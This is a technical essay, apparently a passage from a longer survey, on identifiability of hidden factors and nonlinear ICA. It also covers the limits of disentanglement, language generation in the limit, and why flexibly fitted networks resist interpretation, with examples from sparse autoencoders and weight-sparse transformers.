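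The masked autoencoder's features reconstructed images best, with an FID of 0.16, but DINOv2's features generated the best new images. *Know, then Draw* (2026) found the same pattern when it trained a model to predict visual tokens in sequence and then to generate images by diffusion. The tokens that reconstructed images best led to the weakest final generator. Tokens that captured content worked well without being trained for reconstruction. With the same data budget, this two-stage approach scored 65.5 on GenEval, compared with 61.2 for diffusion training on pixels alone.

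In 2026, Singh and colleagues combined the two ways of borrowing features in a model that generates DINOv3 features and also aligns its early layers with them. Summing the outputs of several DINOv3 layers improved the reconstructions without retraining the encoder. The model reached an FID of 1.06 after 80 passes through ImageNet. It scored 2.17 on Yang and colleagues' metric, which averages over six encoders, compared with 3.26 for the previous best model that had no additional training on that metric.

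Feng and colleagues likewise found that generators trained with the help of an external encoder had most of the best results in their comparison across fourteen encoders. But these generators get their features from networks trained separately, often on more images. Their success therefore shows that good features help generation, but not that training a generator is the best way to learn them.

Singh and colleagues also tested which features help image generation, using 27 encoders. When the model generated an encoder's features, higher probe accuracy correlated with better images (0.81). When the model generated SD-VAE codes and only aligned its layers with the encoder, higher probe accuracy went with slightly worse images. In that setup, better images correlated with stronger spatial structure (0.89), measured by whether nearby patches have more similar features than distant ones.

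Even when a model generates the features directly, their probe accuracy can be a misleading guide to generation quality. WebSSL-1B and DINOv2-B had nearly the same probe accuracy, 84.1% and 83.9%, but after 20 passes through the data, the FID (lower is better) was 8.60 with WebSSL-1B features and 3.75 with DINOv2-B features, which had much stronger spatial structure. Generation is another downstream task with its own requirements, so a classification test can't identify the best features for it.

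## Structure discovery and when hidden factors can be recovered

A code can be useful for a task without containing the factors that generated the data. In the diamond example, the feature x₁² − x₂² always shows whether the two sources have the same sign, but it is neither of the sources. The goal of structure discovery is to recover s₁ and s₂ themselves. Success on later tasks can't establish that a code contains them, and neither can a good likelihood, since three models of the diamond had the same perfect density but different codes. Hyvärinen and colleagues therefore choose a criterion that doesn't depend on a task: identifiability, which guarantees that with unlimited data a model can fit only by finding the true factors.

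### Identifiability and the simulated coin

A model with parameters θ is identifiable if, for any two parameter values θ₁ and θ₂,

p_θ₁(x) = p_θ₂(x) for every x implies θ₁ = θ₂.

Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, illustrate the definition with a biased coin. If the only parameter is the probability of heads, the model is identifiable, because the share of heads in a long run of flips reveals it. Now suppose a program simulates the coin by drawing a hidden number z from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reporting heads if z is positive. The probability of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ, so it is 69% both for μ = 1 and σ = 2 and for μ = 10 and σ = 20. A million flips would give a precise estimate of that 69% but no information about whether μ is 1 or 10.

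Either pair of values gives a perfect density and perfect samples, so the ambiguity matters only to someone who wants to know μ. The ambiguity comes from the model, so a better training method can't remove it. Researchers often accept a weaker form of identifiability, in which the data determine the parameters except for changes that don't matter, such as reordering the sources.

### Clustering from distances alone

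Many clustering methods see only the distances between points, and Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, asked what such a method could achieve. He proposed three conditions:

- Scale invariance: multiplying all distances by the same number doesn't change the clusters.
- Richness: for every way of dividing the points into groups, there are distances for which the method returns it.
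- Consistency: shrinking distances within clusters and stretching distances between them doesn't change the clusters.

No method satisfies all three. Richness guarantees that the method puts all the points in one cluster for some set of distances, and makes every point its own cluster for another. Let a be the smallest distance in the first set and b the largest in the second. Consistency lets us shrink every distance in the first set to a without breaking up the cluster, and stretch every distance in the second to b without joining any points. The method therefore joins all the points when they are a apart and separates them all when they are b apart. But multiplying the distances by b/a turns the first case into the second, so scale invariance requires the same clustering in both.

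A clustering method can satisfy any two of the conditions together. Single linkage starts with each point in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters. Kleinberg showed that its stopping rule determines which condition it violates.

| Stop merging when | Scale invariance | Richness | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| k clusters remain | Yes | No | Yes |
| The next distance exceeds a fixed length | No | Yes | Yes |
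| The next distance exceeds a fixed fraction of the largest one | Yes | Yes | No |

For example, if three points lie at 0, 1 and 3 on a line and the fraction is 0.3, the largest distance is 3, so the limit is 0.9 and all three points stay separate. Moving the last point to 10 only stretches distances between clusters, but it raises the limit to 3, so the first two points merge. K-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of k centres, also violates consistency.

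Consistency is the easiest condition to question. Suppose a cluster has four points, and we shrink the distance within each of two pairs almost to zero. Most people would now see two clusters, but consistency requires the four points to stay in one. The blog post *a negative impossibility theorem* (2013) describes how to get around Kleinberg's result by changing the conditions slightly.

The theorem also doesn't cover methods that assume a model of how the groups arose. If the data come from a mixture of a finite number of bell curves, the density determines the curves and their weights, apart from their order. This result depends on each group having the assumed shape. If a real group is bent like a banana, the same model will describe it as several groups.

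### Linear mixtures

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the data vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. For the diamond, both mixtures have variance 1/3 and they are uncorrelated, so the variance along a direction at angle φ is

(cos²φ)/3 + (sin²φ)/3 = 1/3.

It is the same in every direction, and PCA has nothing to choose between.

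If the sources were Gaussian, no other method could do better. The density of two independent standard Gaussian sources depends only on s₁² + s₂². The mixing formulas give x₁² + x₂² = s₁² + s₂², so the mixtures have exactly the same density as the sources. Any other rotation would also leave the density unchanged. Hyvärinen and colleagues add that means and covariances determine a Gaussian distribution completely, but n signals have only about n²/2 different covariances, too few to determine the n² unknown entries of the mixing matrix.

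Independent component analysis (ICA) assumes that the sources are independent and that at most one of them is Gaussian. One way to find them uses the central limit theorem, by which sums of independent variables tend to be closer to a bell curve than the variables themselves. ICA therefore searches for the directions in which the data look least Gaussian. A convenient measure is the average fourth power divided by the square of the variance, which is 3 for a bell curve. For a direction at angle φ from s₁ in the diamond example, it is

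3 − 1.2 (cos⁴φ + sin⁴φ).

This is 2.4 for x₁ and x₂, which lie at 45 degrees, and reaches its minimum of 1.8 exactly at s₁ and s₂. Once we fix the scale, eight solutions remain, because s₁ and s₂ can come in either order and each can have either sign.

A short proof shows why only Gaussian sources cause trouble. Let g₁(s₁) and g₂(s₂) be the log densities of the sources, and suppose that rotating the sources by an angle φ gives two new variables, y₁ and y₂, that are also independent. The joint log density is then a function of y₁ plus a function of y₂, so its mixed derivative with respect to y₁ and y₂ is zero. Writing the same derivative in terms of the sources gives

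sin φ cos φ [g₂″(s₂) − g₁″(s₁)] = 0 for all s₁ and s₂.

Either the angle is a multiple of 90 degrees, which only swaps the sources or changes their signs, or both second derivatives equal the same constant. A log density with a constant second derivative is a parabola, so the density itself is a bell curve. The flat sources of the diamond aren't smooth enough for this version of the proof, but Hyvärinen and colleagues note that the proof also works with the Fourier transforms of the densities.

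The same theory can be used to find the direction of cause and effect. Suppose x₁ = e₁ and x₂ = 0.5x₁ + e₂, where e₁ and e₂ are independent outside influences. If they are Gaussian, a model in which x₂ causes x₁ can fit equally well. If they aren't, ICA recovers e₁ = x₁ and e₂ = x₂ − 0.5x₁. Only e₁ depends on a single observed variable, x₁, so x₁ is the cause. This assumes that x₁ and x₂ don't cause each other and that no unobserved variable affects both.

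### The Darmois construction

ICA solves the diamond because it assumes that the mixing is linear. Without that assumption, independence no longer determines the sources. The mathematician Georges Darmois found the reason in the early 1950s, and the autoregressive flow from the section on likelihood is an example of his construction. Its first code is the distribution function of x₁, which for positive x₁ is

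u₁ = 1 − (√2 − x₁)²/4.

Its second code, the position of x₂ within its interval, is

u₂ = ½ [x₂/(√2 − |x₁|) + 1].

The two codes are uniform and independent of each other. When rescaled to run from −1 to 1, they have the same joint distribution as the true sources.

However, u₁ still mixes the two sources, because it depends only on their sum. For example, the points (s₁, s₂) = (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8) both have x₁ = 0.71 and u₁ = 0.875, and their u₂ values are 0.8 and 0.2 respectively. Nobody can tell from the points alone whether they came from mixing s₁ and s₂ linearly or from mixing u₁ and u₂ by the inverse of the formulas above. Rotating the data by different angles before applying the construction gives infinitely many other answers. Hyvärinen and colleagues point out that the construction would always make the first observed variable an independent component, whatever it measures,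 which is absurd.

Variational autoencoders usually have this problem and the Gaussian one as well, since their latent variables follow a standard normal distribution. Rotating the code and building the opposite rotation into the decoder leaves p_θ(x) unchanged.

### Experiments on disentanglement

Many researchers still hoped to use modified variational autoencoders to find the factors behind images. They called a representation disentangled if a change in one true factor, such as the position or colour of an object, changed only one coordinate of the code. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that finding such a representation is impossible without further assumptions. For any independent latent variables, infinitely many one-to-one functions preserve the distribution but make every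 new coordinate depend on every old one. The function from (s₁, s₂) to the rescaled Darmois codes is one of them.

The theorem is about arbitrary data, but real images might have properties that help a network recover the true factors. To test this, Locatello and colleagues trained six methods on seven collections of images whose factors they knew. They used six strengths of the added penalty and 50 random seeds for each setting, which produced 12,600 models, and scored these on six measures of disentanglement.

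The choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in the scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the remaining 41% came from the random seed. Because of the seed, a run with a bad setting often scored higher than a run with a good one.

Users can't recognise the good runs by their disentanglement scores, because computing those scores requires the true factors. Locatello and colleagues tried quantities that can be computed without labels, including the reconstruction error and the evidence lower bound, and found no consistent relationship with disentanglement. They also tried choosing the setting on data with known factors. With the same images and measure but a new seed, the chosen setting did at least as well as a randomly selected model 80.7% of the time. This fell to 59.3% on different images, and to 54.9% when the measure changed too.

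Locatello and colleagues also compared accuracy with 100 labels to accuracy with 10,000, and found that higher disentanglement scores did not reliably reduce the number of labels a later task needed. This evidence is weaker than the rest because few of the models were well disentangled. The longer version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that whether a representation counts as disentangled can depend on the measure used.

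### Time structure and changing conditions

The Darmois construction needs data points that are independent draws from one distribution, so it fails if the distribution of the sources changes. Suppose we collect a second batch of data from the two microphones while s₁ varies only between −0.5 and 0.5. The old Darmois codes are no longer independent, although the true sources still are. When s₁ + s₂ is 0, u₂ now ranges from 0.25 to 0.75, and as s₁ + s₂ approaches its new maximum of 1.5, u₂ approaches 0. Requiring codes to be independent in both batches rules out more alternatives, and with enough different conditions only the true sources remain.

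Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016), in *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA*, turned this idea into a learning method. They divide a time series into segments and train a network to tell which segment each data point came from. The network's last layer is a linear classifier, and the layer before it provides the features.

A small example shows how this can undo an unknown nonlinear mixing. Suppose s₁ is Gaussian with variance 1 in the first segment and 4 in the second, while s₂ doesn't change. By the change-of-variables formula, the log density of x is the log density of the sources plus a Jacobian term that depends on the mixing. The mixing is the same in both segments, so the Jacobian term cancels when we subtract:

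log p₂(x) − log p₁(x) = ⅜ s₁² − log 2.

Here p₁ and p₂ are the densities of x in the two segments. As in noise-contrastive estimation, a classifier that separates the segments learns this difference, and we can use it to calculate s₁² for every x without knowing the mixing function.

Usually all the sources change at once, and each pair of segments gives a different weighted sum of functions of the sources. If there are more segments than sources and the changes are varied enough, the features are a linear mixture of all these functions, which linear ICA can separate. This recovers only a function of each source. In the example that function is the square, so we can't learn the sign of s₁.

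Permutation-contrastive learning instead uses the dependence of each source in a time series on its own past. The network is trained to distinguish real pairs of neighbouring time points from pairs in which one point is chosen at random. Hyvärinen and colleagues explain that this adds constraints because each source must be independent of the others' past values as well as their present ones. Each source's dependence on its past must be strong enough and non-Gaussian in a suitable sense.

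Time isn't essential. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, replace the segment number with any observed auxiliary variable u that affects the distribution of the sources, such as a class label or the person a measurement came from. Their identifiable variational autoencoder differs from the ordinary one in its prior, p(z|u), which changes with u. Their main theorem assumes that

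- the latent variables are independent of one another once u is known, and their distributions belong to the exponential family, which includes the bell curve;
- the mixing function never sends two different codes to the same point, apart from added noise;
- u takes enough values, with sufficiently different effects on the latent variables.

Recovery requires nk + 1 values of u, where n is the number of latent variables and k is the number of ways u can change each one. For example, five Gaussian latent variables whose means and variances both change require 11 values. Under mild extra conditions, the model then recovers the latent variables up to their order and a separate transformation of each. If the latent variables are Gaussian and only their means change, the model can recover them only up to a linear mixture, and more data won't separate them.

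Khemakhem and colleagues tested the model on five artificial sources with 40 segments of 1,000 points each. The average correlation between true and recovered sources was above 95%, while an ordinary variational autoencoder and two of the disentanglement methods did not recover them. They had generated the data to satisfy the theorem's assumptions, so the result shows that training can work when those assumptions hold. They withdrew a claim that the theorem covered discrete data after finding an error in the proof.

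### How far the assumptions can be checked

Data can contradict some of these assumptions. If the recovered components depend on each other within a segment, either the model is wrong or training has failed. The fitted parameters also show whether the segments differ enough. But finding independent components doesn't confirm that the true sources are independent, because the real process may lie outside the model.

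It is harder to check whether the mixing is one-to-one, because nobody observes its inputs. *Disentanglement Beyond Generative Models with Riemannian ICA* (2026) describes the assumption of an invertible decoder as a core limitation of ICA, because it can conflict with the shape of the data. For example, an object's orientation varies around a circle, and no continuous one-to-one function maps a line onto a circle. The theorems also assume that training finds the best solution, but Hyvärinen and colleagues describe finding it as a typical practical problem in deep learning.

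Outside knowledge can help check inferred structure. Khemakhem and colleagues used their model to infer which parts of the brain's hippocampal region influence each other, and compared the result with known anatomy. Two of the inferred connections could not be direct links anatomically, but both could be indirect effects. Time-contrastive learning produced errors that indirect effects couldn't explain.

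In another application, a network learned nonlinear components from the magnetic brain signals of 652 people. The components made it substantially easier to tell when 24 other participants were meditating. This shows that the components are useful, but not that they are the true sources of brain activity. Hyvärinen and colleagues concede that such results don't quite prove the value of identifiability.

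### Recent results with other assumptions

Several papers from 2026 try to do without time structure and auxiliary variables. In *Beyond ICA*, Wu (2026) assumes that the latent variables form several Gaussian clusters with unknown membership and that the decoder is piecewise affine (linear plus a constant on each piece), as many neural networks are. The clusters replace the observed conditions. Two clusters can be enough, whereas the earlier theorems need more than 2n conditions for n Gaussian latent variables.

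This approach requires a different set of conditions. The arrangement of clusters must have no symmetry, since otherwise we could swap codes without changing the data. Each piece of the decoder must have an edge that is visible in the data and not shared with any other piece. No two combinations of cluster and piece may produce the same bell curve. Wu shows that this last condition holds for almost all parameter values, and describes the approach as trading one set of assumptions for another.

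Under these conditions, the data determine the latent distribution and the decoder up to a linear map and a shift. The factors are still mixed together, and separating them requires the coordinates to be independent within each cluster. The decoder needn't be one-to-one. If several codes could have produced the same observation, we can learn how probable each one is, but not which one actually produced it.

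Another option is to restrict the mixing. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) proves identifiability for mixing functions that satisfy a local version of orthogonality, if at most one latent variable is Gaussian. Such a result is more useful when the restriction permits more nonlinearity. Hyvärinen and colleagues show that a function whose matrix of derivatives is exactly orthogonal everywhere must be linear apart from a shift. One can also aim to recover less. *Provable Subspace Identification of Nonlinear Multi-view CCA* (2026) uses several views of the same data to identify the space that the shared signals span, but not the exact mixing.

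Hidden factors may also cause one another. Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian Rank Constraint for Learning Structure of Nonlinear Latent Variable Models*, look for signs of them in the observed density. In the linear Gaussian case, suppose a single hidden factor influences four measurements with strengths a₁ to a₄ and is their only connection. If it has variance 1, the covariance of measurements i and j is a_i a_j, so

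cov(x₁, x₃) cov(x₂, x₄) = cov(x₁, x₄) cov(x₂, x₃).

Two hidden factors would generally break this equality. Li and colleagues replace the covariances with mixed second derivatives of the log density, which extends the test to many nonlinear relationships. The extension is exact only under a condition on how the hidden factors affect the measurements, but approximately right when noise is low or the nonlinearity is moderate. When each measurement depends on one hidden factor, the method recovers the causal graph of the factors up to Markov equivalence. The direction of some arrows may remain undetermined, because reversing them would imply the same independences.

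Even when data determine a hidden structure uniquely, finding it can take too much computation to be practical. In the problem of learning parities with noise, each example is a string of random bits with a label. The label indicates whether an odd number of the bits in certain secret positions are 1, but it is sometimes wrong. A modest number of examples is enough to determine the secret positions, yet nobody knows an efficient way to find them. *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (Peng, 2026) builds a structure-discovery problem on this one. If learning parities with noise is as hard as researchers believe, no efficient method can recover even a rough version of the structure from samples, although the samples contain enough information. An efficient method exists if the learner may also choose points and ask whether they belong to the observed set.

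### Generating a language without identifying it

Formal language theory separates sampling from structure discovery unusually clearly. Here, a language is a set of strings. An opponent secretly picks a language K from a known list and reveals its strings one at a time, in any order, until every string has eventually appeared. After each string, the learner guesses which language it is. The learner identifies K in the limit if, from some point on, every guess is right. As *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory* (2026) recounts, Gold proved in 1967 that this is always possible for a finite list but impossible for certain infinite ones.

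Integers can stand in for strings. Let A₀ contain the integers from 0 upwards, A₁ those from −1 upwards, A₂ those from −2 upwards and so on, and let A_∞ contain all integers. The opponent reveals 0, 1, 2 and so on until the learner guesses A₀. Then it reveals −1 and continues upwards until the learner guesses A₁, and repeats this for each later language. If at some stage the learner never makes the expected guess, the opponent keeps revealing that language's integers, and the learner fails to identify it. Otherwise every integer eventually appears, so K is A_∞, but the learner has guessed wrong infinitely often.

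In 2024, Kleinberg and Mullainathan changed the task. Instead of naming the language K, the learner must eventually produce only new strings that belong to K. This is trivial in the example, because any unseen positive integer works. According to *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026), they proved that the new task is possible for every list of infinite languages, including lists for which identification is impossible.

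At each step of the general method, the learner discards the languages that contradict the strings so far. Among the remaining languages near the start of the list, it finds each one that is contained in every remaining language listed before it, and generates from the last of these. Eventually, every language that comes before K on the list and doesn't contain all of K has been contradicted, so K passes this test. Any later language that passes must be contained in K. From then on, every new string the learner generates is valid, although it can't detect when this point has been reached.

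A cautious learner can leave out part of K. The one in the example never produces a negative integer, even when K contains all of them. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas studied generators that must also have breadth, which in its exact form means that they can eventually produce everything in K and nothing else. The opponent's earlier strategy defeats any such generator, because the generator's range of outputs would have to settle on the right language.

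Their results generalize this connection. According to the literature summary in *Flood and Harvest* (2026), exact breadth is possible only under Angluin's 1980 condition for identification. Every language on the list must have a finite set of telltale strings that no smaller language on the list fully contains. A_∞ has no such set, because any finite collection of integers also fits into some A_i. A weaker version of the condition applies to approximate breadth.

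Negative examples, which are strings labelled as not in K, make breadth possible again. In the integer example, the learner can assume K is A_∞ until it sees a negative example. If −4 is not in K but −3 is, K must be A₃.

Allowing a generator to make mistakes doesn't always let it cover more of K. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) constructs a list of languages for which coverage doesn't improve even if the generator may produce any number of invalid strings. For other lists, some rate of errors is unavoidable, and accepting a higher rate doesn't increase coverage.

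## Why flexible approximation conflicts with inspection

Recovering hidden factors takes assumptions, such as independent sources and linear mixing. The best density models and samplers make few assumptions of this kind. They are black-box approximations, large networks whose parameters have no assigned meaning. Many researchers would like to have both advantages in an inspectable model, one that fits photographs or text well and whose internal quantities we can read as statements about the data. There is an argument against expecting this:

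1. A large enough network can fit almost any distribution.
2. The training loss depends only on the network's outputs, such as a density, a score or a predicted token.
3. Many different internal arrangements produce the same outputs.
4. To read an internal quantity as a statement about the source of the data, we need a reason to think it corresponds to something in that source.
5. A good fit is therefore not enough to justify the reading. Constraints on the network might justify it, but they can make the fit worse.

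Two small networks for the diamond example show the problem. The density is 1/4 wherever |x₁| + |x₂| ≤ √2. A "sum network" computes |x₁| and |x₂| and adds them. A "maximum network" computes |x₁ + x₂| and |x₁ − x₂| and takes the larger. The results are always equal; for x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = −0.3, both are 0.9. Both networks therefore give the correct density everywhere, and no test of their outputs can distinguish them. But x₁ + x₂ is √2 s₁ and x₁ − x₂ is √2 s₂, so the maximum network computes the sizes of the two hidden sources. The sum network computes only the sizes of the mixtures, so it would be wrong to interpret its internal quantities as the sources.

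Other differences between networks are harmless. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, point out that reordering the units in a layer doesn't change what the network computes. For a common type of unit, we can also double the input and halve the output. Neither change affects what a unit responds to.

How much a constraint worsens a model's fit depends on whether the constraint is true of the data. A single bell curve is easy to read, since its parameters are a mean and a covariance matrix, but the best bell curve for the diamond has an average log-likelihood 0.35 nats per point below that of the true density. Linear ICA with flat sources is just as easy to read and matches the true density, because the diamond is a linear mixture of flat sources.

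We can also read a network more modestly, as a description of its own computation. "This network adds |x₁| and |x₂|" is true of the sum network, and we could confirm it by experiment, but it doesn't explain how the data arose. For claims about the source, Hyvärinen and colleagues write that it "seems futile" to interpret a model's parameters or latent variables if the model isn't identifiable.

Statisticians had a similar dispute before large networks existed. Leo Breiman (2001) described two groups in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*. Data modellers assume that a fairly simple random process produced the data and interpret its fitted parameters, while algorithmic modellers treat the process as unknown and judge a method by how well it predicts new data. Breiman favoured the algorithmic approach and objected that conclusions drawn from a badly fitting model describe the model rather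 than nature.

Breiman also pointed out that simple models can have many equally good versions. There are 142,506 ways to choose five variables out of 30 for a linear regression, and many of these regressions may predict almost equally well while implying that different variables matter. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

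### One objective, readable and unreadable models

Score matching and noise-contrastive estimation have produced both readable models and black boxes. Hyvärinen and Gutmann used these methods to fit energy-based models to small patches of natural photographs. The simplest models of this kind have the form

log p(x) = Σ_i g(w_i · x) + c,

where x is the list of pixel values, g is a fixed function and c is a constant. Each w_i contains one weight per pixel, so we can display it as a small picture. After training, many of these pictures look like a short edge or bar at a particular position and angle. Since w_i affects the density only through the product w_i · x, we can read it as a statement about photographs: most patches contain little of this edge, and a few contain a lot of it. A second layer of weights can show which edges tend to be strong together.

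If there are as many features as dimensions, the model is a form of linear ICA, and the identifiability theorem for ICA supports the reading. The theorem doesn't directly cover models with more features or a second layer. It also assumes that patches are linear mixtures of independent sources. In real scenes, objects hide one another instead of adding together, so the edges are better understood as a summary of regularities in photographs than as the causes of those regularities.

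Diffusion models use score matching to train much larger networks. The loss depends on the network only through the score it computes, and a network with billions of weights can compute nearly the same score in a vast number of ways. None of those weights has a meaning assigned in advance. The small models were readable because of their restricted form, and score matching does not impose that form on a network.

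In *Publications by topic*, Hyvärinen lists nonlinear ICA methods for which "we can actually prove that the method recovers the independent components". Under a separate heading, he describes modelling the density as "an alternative goal" and lists a 2018 paper that uses score matching to train neural networks that can approximate any log density.

### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

Planetary orbits are a good test of what a predictive network learns, because we know the law behind them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated 10 million solar systems and turned each one into a sequence of positions. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, leaving less than 0.01% of the variation in positions unexplained.

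More than one method can predict an orbit this well. Kepler's geometric method fits an ellipse to the earlier positions and continues along it. Newton's method calculates the sun's pull at the planet's current position and updates the planet's velocity. Both give the same orbit, but only Newton's involves a force. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) describes this as the difference between predicting what happens next and capturing the mechanism that causes it.

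Vafa and colleagues tested the transformer by training it further on small amounts of data for new tasks and checking how it generalised. They first created 100 artificial tasks whose answers were linear functions of the Newtonian state (the masses, relative positions and relative velocities). A model that relies on this state should give similar answers for orbits with similar states. The transformer failed this test because it could give similar answers for orbits with very different states and very different answers for orbits with nearly identical states.

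They also trained it to predict the strength of the force on each planet, which by Newton's law is proportional to m₁m₂/r². To summarise its predictions, they used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that matches a set of numbers. They got five different formulas from five samples of solar systems, all wrong. One was cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't depend on the distance r. When Vafa and colleagues repeated the procedure with a comparison model that received the true state, they recovered the correct law in every sample.

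The comparison is not entirely fair, because the comparison model received the masses directly. The force on a light planet is proportional to its mass, but its orbit hardly depends on that mass, so the positions contain almost no information about it. But this difference doesn't explain why some formulas leave out the distance, which the transformer could have worked out from the positions.

Experiments with the board game Othello suggest that such models learn which next moves are legal rather than the full board. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same board, and a model that relies on the board should treat those sequences alike in any new task that depends only on the board. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, a transformer scored 0.70 after training on Othello games and 0.71 without that training, although about 90% of the trained model's top predictions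 were legal moves. Vafa and colleagues also trained another type of model to reconstruct the board. Even when the reconstructed board was wrong, it often had the right set of legal moves, which is what the model needs to predict the next move.

Other researchers have trained simple probes that read the Othello board from a network's internal activity. Vafa and colleagues reply that probes may be able to read several different descriptions of the game and can't show which one the network uses. Their own test measures how a network adapts to further training on new tasks, so it could miss knowledge that the network has but doesn't use in that training.

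### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) makes a more direct comparison by looking inside two networks with the same outputs. Each network draws a single picture. It receives a pixel's horizontal and vertical coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. Each internal unit also produces one number per pixel, so we can display every unit as a picture too.

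Visitors to the website Picbreeder bred pictures by repeatedly choosing their favourites from 15 variants, and in this way discovered a network that draws a skull. Kumar and colleagues rearranged this network into ordinary layers without changing what it computes. They then trained a second network with the same architecture to reproduce the skull, starting from random weights and using gradient descent, the standard method. The two networks draw pictures that look identical.

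In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and separate units correspond to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. A single unit can produce symmetry by computing a bell-shaped function of the horizontal coordinate. The unit has the same value at mirrored points on either side of the centre line, so anything computed from it alone is symmetric. In the trained network, the two halves don't match until the output layer.

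The networks also respond differently to changes in a single weight. In the bred network, one weight controls the height of the mouth and another makes the skull wink, whereas changing any weight in the trained network distorts the picture in a way that has no recognisable meaning. The trained network might have contained the same features in a rotated form, with each one spread over many units. Kumar and colleagues tested this by examining the principal components of the units' activity and by changing many weights at once in random directions, but the network still looked disorganised.

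The study analyses only a few pictures, and people had chosen the bred networks' ancestors over many generations. It shows that networks with the same output can have very different internals, but not how common this is in large models. For language models, Kumar and colleagues report that GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but answered 10 instead of 9 for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese in all three. Six trials with a model from 2020 are weak evidence about current models. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that such errors can disappear as models grow, but argue that the internal disorder could remain.

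### Features that change with the random seed

Researchers often inspect a trained language model with a sparse autoencoder. It converts a layer's activations, the list of numbers that the layer produces for a token, into a much longer list in which nearly all entries are zero. A decoder reconstructs the activations by adding up a fixed direction for each nonzero entry. Researchers call each entry a feature and label it by looking at the texts that activate it, such as texts with percentage signs.

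A sparse autoencoder is itself an unsupervised model, trained to reconstruct its data, so we can ask whether its features are unique. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They matched each feature in one autoencoder to a feature in the other, and counted the two as shared if their encoder directions and their decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

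For the small language model Pythia 160M, the autoencoders had 32,768 features each and shared 42% of them. For Llama 3 8B, the autoencoders had 131,000 features each and shared only 30%. Even with nine autoencoders trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in one had no match in any of the other eight.

The shared features are not coincidences, because Pythia's activations have 768 dimensions, and the best match for a random direction among 32,768 others would typically have a cosine of only about 0.15. Many of the unmatched features also make sense. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well. A single autoencoder therefore misses many features that are just as easy to interpret as the ones it finds.

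Longer training increased the overlap, while more features reduced it. An older type of autoencoder with a different sparsity penalty was more consistent. The autoencoder's design affects how stable the results are, but more stable results aren't necessarily closer to what the network uses. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating the features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations rather than a complete list of the network's concepts.

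### What sparse weights cost

We can also train a network to be easier to interpret. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each unit then has few connections, which makes the network less likely to spread one concept over many units.

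They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the network, called a circuit, that could still do the task with all other units frozen at their average values. Circuits in a sparse model were about one-sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary dense model with the same prediction loss.

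The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. Near the input, one unit detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention head, the part of a transformer that copies information between tokens, uses the detector to find the opening mark and copies its type to the current position. The model then outputs the matching mark. Deleting this circuit makes the model much worse at the task, so the rest of the network can't easily replace it.

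Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all preceding tokens, and a later head compares the average with a threshold. The average falls as the list gets longer. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give 0.05, less than the 0.1 from a single bracket among 10. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would close long nested lists incorrectly, and it did, which supports their reading of the circuit much better than plausibility alone would. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

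Making a model of fixed size sparser gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. Adding weights while keeping the number of nonzero ones constant improved both, but the larger models needed more computation. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. Part of this difference comes from hardware and training methods that suit dense networks, so better engineering could reduce it. The researchers still think sparse networks are unlikely ever to approach the efficiency of dense ones, and they had difficulty keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

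Even the sparse models are only partly readable. Gao and colleagues chose three circuits for their apparent simplicity and took about a day to interpret each by hand. In more complex tasks, concepts were still spread over several units. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights and reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse transformers had an explanation that passed its tests, far more than in dense models.

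### When a simple model loses nothing

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, Cynthia Rudin (2019) argues that simple, readable models often perform as well as complex ones when the data consist of meaningful, well-organised variables. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It can draw on more than 130 factors, and its formula is secret. A model with three short rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted new arrests about as accurately.

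Rudin uses the Rashomon effect to argue for readable models. If many different models fit the data about equally well, at least one of them may be simple. The skull experiment supports this in one respect, because a readable solution existed that was just as accurate. Both networks had the same architecture, so training could have produced the bred network's weights and drawn the same picture, but gradient descent didn't find them.

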